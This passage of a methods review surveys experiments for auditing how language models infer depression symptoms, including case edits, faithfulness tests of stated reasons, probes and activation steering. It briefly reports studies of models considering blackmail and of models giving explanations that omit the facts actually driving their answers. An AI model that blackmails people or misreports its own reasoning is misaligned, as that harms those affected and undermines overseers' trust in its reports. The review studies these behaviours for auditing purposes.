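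In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) varied details that should make little or no difference to a patient's estimated risk of hospitalization. They created 50 synthetic psychiatric profiles with 15 clinical details each, then added other details, such as eye color and pet preference, in batches of five, up to a total of 50. Four models estimated the risk for each version of each profile under four prompts, answering five times per prompt, for a total of 44,000 runs.

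The change from baseline grew significantly with the number of added details in ten of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, or eight by the paper's stricter threshold. GPT-4o mini showed the effect under every prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed it under only one, where it did not meet the stricter threshold. These results are more mixed than the abstract suggests, since it reports a significant effect across all models and prompts.

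The first five details produced the largest jump, but this is hard to interpret because the outcome was the absolute difference from the baseline score. The baseline's difference from itself is zero, but random variation makes every later difference positive on average. When each score is the average of five answers, chance alone would produce a difference of about half the standard deviation of a single answer. Using signed differences, or running the baseline twice, would show how much of the jump is real.

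Adding irrelevant details is still a useful control for the appetite study. If a remark about a sister's phone call raises the estimate as much as a remark about sleep does, the sleep coefficient does not measure an effect specific to sleep.

In *Beyond Binary Audits*, Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026) varied both the patient and the answer options. They took ten descriptions of patients recovering from surgery, gave each eight combinations of race and gender, and crossed these with 20 combinations of mental illness, opioid tolerance and earlier pain. The model had to decide whether to prescribe an opioid and for how long.

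Changing the answer options had the most striking effect. An expert had marked a one-week supply as correct for all ten original cases. When the researchers added "two weeks" and "none of the above" to the original options of one and four weeks, without changing the cases, average accuracy across four models fell by 0.21. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.675. Giving the models excerpts from clinical guidelines reduced the average drop to 0.14. Demographic differences were small in comparison, except for Llama 3.1 without guidelines.

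Roy and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could not measure random variation between runs. Their result suggests that a coefficient in questionnaire points may also depend on the answer options. Repeating part of the appetite experiment on a scale from 0 to 10 would show whether the relative effects of mood and sleep stay the same.

All these experiments measure how stated facts affect a decision or a rating, and none has the model estimate a symptom that the case leaves out. The closest published design seems to be an early one. *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4* crossed high and low levels of two factors, feeling like a burden and feeling that one belongs. It then had the models rate a fictional woman's mental pain, suicidal thoughts and resilience, among other things. With these four conditions, it could have tested an interaction of the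 kind described above.

### Editing the score or the essay

Randomised cases can show that a statement about sleep affects the appetite estimate, but not how. In the depression study's two-step prompt, GPT-4 wrote down a sleep score before it estimated appetite. The statement in the essay could therefore affect the estimate directly or through that score. An analyst can separate these routes by editing either the statement or the score while keeping the other fixed.

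The experiment needs two versions of each essay, identical except for the passage about sleep. One writer wakes briefly on some nights, and the other lies awake until four nearly every night. The analyst supplies the essay with Step 1 already complete and asks the model only for Step 2. Each essay appears once with a stated sleep score of 1 and once with a score of 3. Invented average appetite scores might look like this:

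| | Sleep score of 1 | Sleep score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Essay describes mild sleep problems | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Essay describes severe sleep problems | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Changing only the score raises the estimate by 0.4 in both rows. Changing only the essay raises it by 0.7 in both columns. In ordinary use, the two change together and the estimate rises from 0.8 to 1.9. A regression would give a coefficient of 0.55 per point of stated sleep, of which 0.20 comes from the score and 0.35 from the essay.

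This table has no interaction, so the effects add up exactly. If the other three averages were all 1.9, the model would seem to use whichever source indicated worse sleep. The score would then have an effect of 1.1 with the mild essay and none with the severe one, and the average of the two effects would not be accurate for either essay.

Both the 0.4 and the 0.7 count as integration, because only information about sleep has changed. To measure surface correlation, the analyst needs another version of the essay that keeps the sleep passage and all the scores but makes the rest of the text bleaker. If the bleaker version also raises the appetite estimate by 0.7, tone affects that estimate as much as the sleep passage does.

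The completed Step 1 also contains a quotation and a reason for each score. An edited score of 1 would contradict the quotation "awake until four" beside it. Leaving out the quotations and reasons in all four conditions avoids this, although the essay and the score still disagree in two of the conditions.

### Whether models follow an edited answer

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited intermediate answers in tasks where a fixed rule determines the result. In one task, 12 models graded chemistry answers by marking several statements as true or false and then calculating a score from those marks. The researchers kept the student's answer the same, changed some of the marks and asked for a new score. On average across the models, the score matched the marks 63% of the time before the edit, but matched both before and after the edit only 46% of the time.

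Larger models did better at grading but sometimes worse when they could solve the task another way. In a task about computer programs, the models listed the value of each variable step by step and then gave the program's output. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, gave an output that matched its own steps 74% of the time. When Somov and colleagues changed a step, the output matched the edited steps only 17% of the time. They conclude that capable models work out the output directly from the program. A model reading an essay about depression can take a similar shortcut by estimating appetite from the text without using the sleep score.

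Telling the models that the edited steps took priority had inconsistent effects. For Qwen3 8B, the instruction raised the share of consistent chemistry grades from 52% to 62%, but its strongest version lowered the equivalent figure in a fact-checking task from 31% to 21%. Letting a separate tool do the calculation nearly closed the gap in most cases, since the models then only had to pass on the edited answers. No such tool can estimate appetite from sleep, because no fixed rule connects the two.

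Edited answers can also have too much influence. In another experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 marketing messages, each with a wrong label that supposedly came from an earlier review. Its accuracy on 219 messages fell from 76% to 68%. A warning to ignore the earlier label prevented the average drop in accuracy, although a similar warning had not helped with numerical ratings.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) set a model's first answer to "Yes" or "No" and measured the change in its answer to a different question about the same thing. In one pair, the first question was whether chess is a sport and the second was whether it is mainly a hobby. The two conversations differed in a single token (a word or part of a word), so only that token could have caused the change in the second answer. Across 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer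 could move the second towards it or away from it. In one model, changing only the general instructions reversed the direction of this influence. An edited sleep score may therefore have a different effect under a different prompt.

The other half of the experiment can use the technique in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), which is to change the prompt, keep the model's response fixed and compare the probabilities of each next token. An analyst could change the essay, keep the reply fixed up to the appetite score and read the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

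Editing a score by hand may understate its effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied models' written reasoning in scenarios where they could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten changes to the reasoning had almost no effect on what the models did, but alternatives the models generated themselves sometimes eliminated the behavior. The paper suggests that text a model would not have written can trigger error correction.

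The depression experiment can also use different sleep scores that the model itself produces. The analyst runs Step 1 many times on the same essay, then compares the later appetite scores in replies with a sleep score of 2 and replies with a sleep score of 3. Because the essay is identical, its tone cannot explain a difference in the appetite scores. But the other scores may vary along with the sleep score, and the method works only for essays where the model's sleep score varies between runs, so it complements the handwritten edit but does not replace it.

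### Making a statement less reliable

Perception researchers use a stricter test, which asks whether a judge gives a cue less weight when the cue becomes less reliable. If two independent, unbiased cues measure the same quantity, the most precise weighted average uses these weights:

weight on cue 1 = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors in each cue. If σ is 0.1 for a text description and 0.2 for an image, the text should get 80% of the weight and the image 20%. If blurring the image doubles its σ to 0.4, its weight should fall to about 6%.

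In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine models on judgments of length, position, distance and duration. Three of the four tasks provided both text and images, and the researchers blurred some of the images. When estimating the ratio of two line lengths, many models gave the blurred images less weight, as the formula for optimal cue combination requires.

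GPT-5 Mini was an exception in the maze task, which asked for the straight-line distance between the ends of a path. Its answers were nearly perfect from the text alone, but when it also had the much less useful image, it gave the image too much weight. Llama 4 Maverick did better than the formula's weighted average, which suggests that it combined the cues in a more complex way. A model's accuracy on one cue at a time was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would combine two.

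For symptoms, the analyst can vary the reliability of the source. The writer reports sleeping either four or eight hours a night, according to a sleep tracker that has always been accurate or one that has been faulty all month. The model's estimate of the writer's appetite should differ less between four and eight hours when the tracker is faulty.

If the difference would be 0.30 with perfectly reliable information, it should be roughly 0.27 at a reliability of .90 and 0.14 at .45. A model that reacts to the words "four hours" regardless of their source would show the same difference at both reliabilities. In the regression, the interaction between hours of sleep and tracker quality tests whether the difference depends on reliability.

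The perception formula does not apply exactly here. Text and image measure the same line, but sleep and mood are different facts, so their weights in an appetite estimate need not add up to 1. A faulty tracker might also make the writer feel worse. This would raise the estimates at both four and eight hours, so it should not create the interaction.

### What the experiments cost

Combining every level of every factor produces some profiles that are rare in real life, such as someone with a good mood, normal sleep and severe suicidal thoughts. Weeber and colleagues deliberately included unrealistic combinations of job, experience and pay in one survey. Panda and colleagues generated related details together to limit nonsensical profiles, such as a retired 19-year-old. Leaving out the strangest profiles reintroduces some correlation between the factors, but a regression can still separate their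 effects if most combinations remain. The analyst can also fit the equation with and without the strangest profiles.

Even the plausible cases in a balanced experiment can occur in different proportions than they do among real patients. In the invented results for Model B, bad sleep adds 0.4 without low mood and 1.0 with it, so its average effect is 0.7 in a balanced experiment, where half the cases have low mood. In a clinic where 90% of patients have low mood, the average effect would be 0.94. Reweighting the cases to match the clinic corrects this.

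Edits often change more than the analyst intended. For example, a person described as lying awake until four may also seem unemployed, young or worried about money. Kapetanovic and colleagues used a note about an earlier score, but it also included the attempt number and described the text as a revision, so they could not attribute the whole effect to the score. They recommend using a matching note with an irrelevant number as a control. For the essays, a separate model call can rate each version for age, employment and mood, which would reveal some of the unintended changes.

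A model may also recognise that the cases are a test, because dozens of tidy texts that differ in one sentence do not look like letters from patients. It may then answer more cautiously or more conventionally. Weeber and colleagues suspect a related problem, trigger words, but their study does not show that any model recognised an experiment. Giving the model one case per conversation prevents it from comparing cases. Editing the sleep passages in real essays, instead of inventing whole cases, makes the texts more natural, but each essay keeps its own tone and other symptoms. Random assignment still works if every essay appears with both good and bad sleep, because the analyst compares the two versions of each essay.

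## Comparing the coefficients with the model's reasons and internal states

A coefficient describes a pattern over many answers, so it can't show whether a sleep problem raised one patient's appetite score. The model's stated reason for a score and its internal state while producing it both concern that one answer. An accurate stated reason, or an accurate reading of the internal state, can also support or undermine an explanation of the coefficient.

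### Asking the model for its weights

The easiest check is to ask the model how much weight it gives each factor. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) tested how accurately GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini report such weights. They first trained both models on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, Macbeth, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the agent always preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The models saw 50 choices per agent but never the weights.

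Each model then made 50 new choices per agent, and the researchers recovered its weights from these with logistic regression. The recovered weights correlated with the random ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They later trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. They also tested preferences that they had not trained, using 100 new agents. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the recovered ones:

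| Preferences | GPT-4o, before report training | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o mini, before | GPT-4o mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | .54 | .74 | .50 | .75 |
| Untrained | .46 | .71 | .40 | .70 |

The original models had never learned the random preferences, and their reports correlated with the recovered weights at only .10 and −.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the correlations of .54 and .50.

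These correlations are weaker evidence about the sizes of the weights than they seem, because about half of the random weights were negative. If the weights were evenly spread, a model that reported the same size for every weight would still achieve a correlation of .87 by always getting right whether an attribute counts for or against an option. The correlation would be about .75 if it got the direction right 93% of the time, and .54 if it did so 81% of the time. Getting the direction right would help little with depression, where almost anyone would guess that worse sleep goes with worse appetite, so the reports would have to get the sizes right.

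To run this check on the depression study, an analyst could ask GPT-4 to divide 100 points among the eight possible predictors of each symptom, as Hoffman's judges did with their nine items, and compare the points with the coefficients. The coefficients for rarely mentioned symptoms are so imprecise that even a perfectly accurate report from GPT-4 would not match them well.

### Whether such reports are introspection

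*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a model's report introspection. The report must depend on internal information that nobody could recover from the input alone. The model must also represent something about its own internal states; using them is not enough, because every answer does so in some way.

Singh and colleagues examined two other kinds of experiment. In the first, models had learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers that used only the input words could predict the labels about as well or better. In the second, models had to detect whether someone had inserted a concept into their internal states. Four open-weight models often reported an insertion when only the prompt's wording had pushed them towards the concept, so they may merely have noticed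 that something was unusual.

Neither result refutes the study of reported weights, which Singh and colleagues credit with strong controls against guessing from the input. But both they and Plunkett and colleagues caution that the models may have been drawing on stored self-knowledge. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught a model to describe Macbeth's preferences as well as to follow them. An accurate description would still be useful for checking a coefficient, whatever its source, but it would describe the model's choices in general and could be wrong about the model's answer for one patient.

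Guessing is a bigger problem for the untrained preferences. A model that chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean and then reports its weights can rely both times on general knowledge of what such a person would like. The same problem applies to GPT-4's associations between symptoms. The analyst should have a different model guess GPT-4's weights. If its guesses match the coefficients as well as GPT-4's own report does, the report could come from textbook knowledge about depression.

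### Checking reasons against edited cases

Reasons for single answers are easier to test, because the analyst can edit the case and see whether the answer changes. In *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, so that the woman now had the other candidate's age and skills, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. In its explanations, it cited age, skills and character but never gender.

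The researchers then applied the idea to 30 questions from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o listed the separate facts in each patient description and rewrote the question once for each fact, so that a reader could no longer determine it. The model under test answered every version 50 times and explained its answers. For each fact, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much removing it changed the distribution of answers. The divergence is 0 if the distribution stays the same, and about 0.33 if one of two possible answers goes from 40% to 80%. Unlike a coefficient, it has no sign, so it doesn't show which answer the fact favoured.

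Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so the researchers fitted one regression to all the questions together. They assumed that facts of the same kind, such as symptoms or test results, have effects of similar size. They also used GPT-4o to judge how often the explanations presented each fact as a reason. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the effects and these rates.

One question described a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She had low blood pressure and a slow pulse, was "alert and oriented", and refused fluids and later meals. The models had to choose the best long-term treatment:

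| Fact | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

The patient's mental status affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, but Claude never mentioned it. A clinician who read only the explanations would have thought that the vital signs and the refusal determined Claude's answers.

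The exact size of that effect depends on GPT-4o's edit. The words "alert and oriented" share a sentence with the note that the patient is anorexic, and an edit that also made that note vaguer would exaggerate the effect. Matton and colleagues found that the edits were generally good but contained some errors. Their method can also underestimate an effect when two facts imply each other, because the model can infer the removed fact from the one that remains.

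Over all 30 questions, faithfulness was .50 for GPT-3.5, .34 for GPT-4o and .30 for Claude. The 90% intervals overlap heavily (Claude's runs from .01 to .59), so the order of the models is uncertain. Even with a faithfulness of .50, a model's explanations could often be misleading.

The depression study already contains half of the data for this comparison, since GPT-4 wrote a reason for every inferred score. An analyst could take the essays that state a sleep problem and count how often the reason for the appetite score cites it, then delete the sleep passages and have GPT-4 score appetite again. If the scores fall even though the reasons cite only the writer's tone, GPT-4 uses the sleep problem without mentioning it. If the reasons cite sleep but the scores stay the same, the reasons sound plausible but don't explain the scores. Another run without reasons would show whether writing the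 reason first changed the score.

### Reading symptoms from internal states

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every word or part of a word, and these numbers make up the model's internal state. Zhu and colleagues looked for symptoms in these numbers in Gemma 3 27B, where each list has 5,376 entries. They took 51 short symptom descriptions from six clinical sources, including the PHQ-9, and grouped them into mood, somatic symptoms and suicidality. The internal states for the three groups were furthest apart at layer 21 of 62, so they averaged each group's states at that layer to get three "symptom vectors".

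To score a new text, the researchers averaged the model's internal states for that text and used least squares to fit a weighted sum of the three vectors to this average. The regression has three predictors and 5,376 rows, one for each entry in the average. Correlated predictors are a problem here because the three vectors point in almost the same direction.

In an invented example with two-entry vectors, the mood vector is (10, 1) and the somatic vector is (10, −1). For a text with the internal state (10, 0.2), multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 100.2 for mood and 99.8 for somatic symptoms, which barely distinguishes the two. Regression removes the overlap and gives 0.6 for mood and 0.4 for somatic symptoms. For a text with a similar internal state, (10, 2), it gives 1.5 and −0.5. Correlated sleep and mood scores make regression coefficients swing in opposite directions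 in the same way.

The condition number, which measures this sensitivity, is 100 in the example and 14,612 for the real vectors. If the vectors in each set have similar lengths, the real coefficients are roughly ten times as sensitive to a disturbance in the worst direction.

Zhu and colleagues used a pseudoinverse because they considered the usual matrix inverse too unstable. The two are identical whenever the usual inverse exists, as they note, and this condition number shows that it does. Unless their software discarded the weakest direction, their correction is therefore ordinary least squares, which separates the symptoms but leaves the coefficients as sensitive as before. Ridge regression would make the coefficients more stable but would also shrink them.

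The paper attributes the overlap to texts about one symptom often mentioning others. Part of the overlap may be unrelated to depression, because averages of raw internal states also contain whatever all English prose has in common. Subtracting the average for neutral texts would probably make the vectors less alike.

The researchers tested the vectors on 423 passages from a memoir, a handbook and Reddit posts. These are the median coefficients:

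| Passages about | Mood | Somatic | Suicidality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Somatic symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each symptom's column, the passages about that symptom score highest, which is the result the paper emphasises. But in each row, suicidality has the largest coefficient, even for passages about sleep or appetite. The coefficients can therefore rank passages on one symptom, but they do not reliably identify which symptom a passage is about. The somatic group also combines sleep, appetite, fatigue and movement, so these vectors cannot show how a sleep problem affects an appetite estimate.

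### Information that does not reach the answer

Finding a symptom in the internal states doesn't show that the answer depends on it. Laubrock divided the judge's side of the lens model into two steps, from the text to the internal state and from the internal state to the answer. For the first step, he trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the text from the internal state. For the second, he compared the probes with the language model's answers.

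One task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table shows how often a true statement ranked above a false one, calculated from the published sensitivities:

| Model | Probe | Answers, base model | Answers after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 100% | 27% | 100% |

The base models already contained the information, but their answers reflected it poorly. Apertus did much worse than chance, perhaps because its answers depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Fine-tuning on example conversations corrected the answers.

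A coefficient near zero from sleep to appetite may mean that the model did not detect the sleep problem, or that it detected the problem but did not use it to estimate appetite. A probe for sleep problems would help to distinguish these cases in a model with public weights, but GPT-4's weights are not public.

Laubrock's main task was to distinguish human-written from AI-generated German texts, and the results give two reasons for caution with such probes. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so a successful probe may be detecting ordinary wording. Also, in several models, a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked short chat messages in the wrong order. Before applying a sleep probe to essays, the analyst should compare it with a word-frequency classifier and test it on essays that people have labelled.

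Training after the base model stage can also make answers worse. On the AI-text task, it lowered the answers' average sensitivity across the six model families. Zhu and colleagues studied a base model because they thought safety training might distort how a model represents symptoms. A clinic would normally use the version trained as an assistant, whose answers may depend quite differently on the same information.

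A small amount of training data can change this. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a fine-tuning run. By the same calculation as in the table, the resulting model ranked AI-written text above human text 94% of the time for newspaper articles but only 34% of the time for chat messages. A clinic that fine-tunes its model should therefore fit the regression again, even if the new examples have little to do with depression.

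### Changing a symptom inside the model

The decisive test is to change the model's internal representation of the stated sleep problem, without changing the essay, and measure whether the appetite estimate changes too. Unlike randomised case descriptions, this test can show that the estimate depends on that representation. No published study appears to have done this with a second, unstated symptom as the outcome, but three have done something similar.

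Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, changed how OLMo 7B internally represented a patient's gender. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and replaced the gendered words with "patient". They recorded the model's internal state at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male", inserted it while the model processed each summary, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. They did the same with "Female". The inserted gender influenced the answers even though the text of each summary stayed the same. The depression test needs the same procedure with a symptom in place of gender.

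In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) changed one symptom and measured others, but in what models wrote about themselves. The model answered 30 questions in each of 50 rounds, and for each answer it saw only its other 29 answers from the round before. Strengthening one depression-related feature in the first 25 rounds also raised the others, and many stayed high after the researchers stopped, when only the written answers could carry the effect forward. The model may have just continued in the tone of the text it had processed, which would be surface correlation.

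The closest match is *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* by Onysk and Huys (2025), who had 704 people answer open questions about eight PHQ-9 symptoms and then fill in the questionnaire. They trained a small network to predict the questionnaire scores from the internal states of Gemma 2 9B. They then used the network to calculate changes to those states that should shift one predicted score by a set amount and leave the other eight as they were, much as a regression coefficient describes the effect of one predictor with the others held fixed. Applying these changes moved most of Gemma's answers in the intended direction, up or down.

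When Onysk and Huys changed a symptom, they measured the effect on that symptom, using text about it. Elsewhere, they had Gemma answer every PHQ-9 item from a person's text about a single symptom, so it inferred appetite scores from texts about sleep, for example. Combining the two procedures would come close to the missing test.

They altered the internal state at the last position before the answer, as did Ahsan and colleagues. A change there might favour the more severe answer options without affecting how the model represents the symptom, so in the depression test the analyst should instead change the state at the words about sleep, in the earlier layers. When Laubrock exchanged the internal states of the judged text between two versions of a model, the exchange had little or no effect in the later layers, probably because the positions after the text had already taken up the relevant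 information.

The analyst should also remove the part of a vector that the symptoms share before adding it. In the two-entry example, adding the somatic vector (10, −1) changes the shared first entry by 10 and the distinctive second entry by only 1. Most of the change would be in what the symptoms have in common, so the analyst would learn little about sleep from a rise in the appetite score.

To check the result, the analyst makes each change, asks for the sleep, mood and appetite scores in separate calls, and compares the averages with those from the unaltered model. Invented results might look like this:

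| Change inside the model | Sleep score | Mood score | Appetite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More severe sleep problem | +1.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Bleaker tone | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the regression for this model had given a coefficient of 0.25 from sleep to appetite, the first row would account for most of it. If the appetite score changed only in the second row, that would suggest surface correlation. The changes should stay within the range that real essays produce, because a very large change can put the model into a state that no text would cause, and its answers in that state are weak evidence of how it scores patients.
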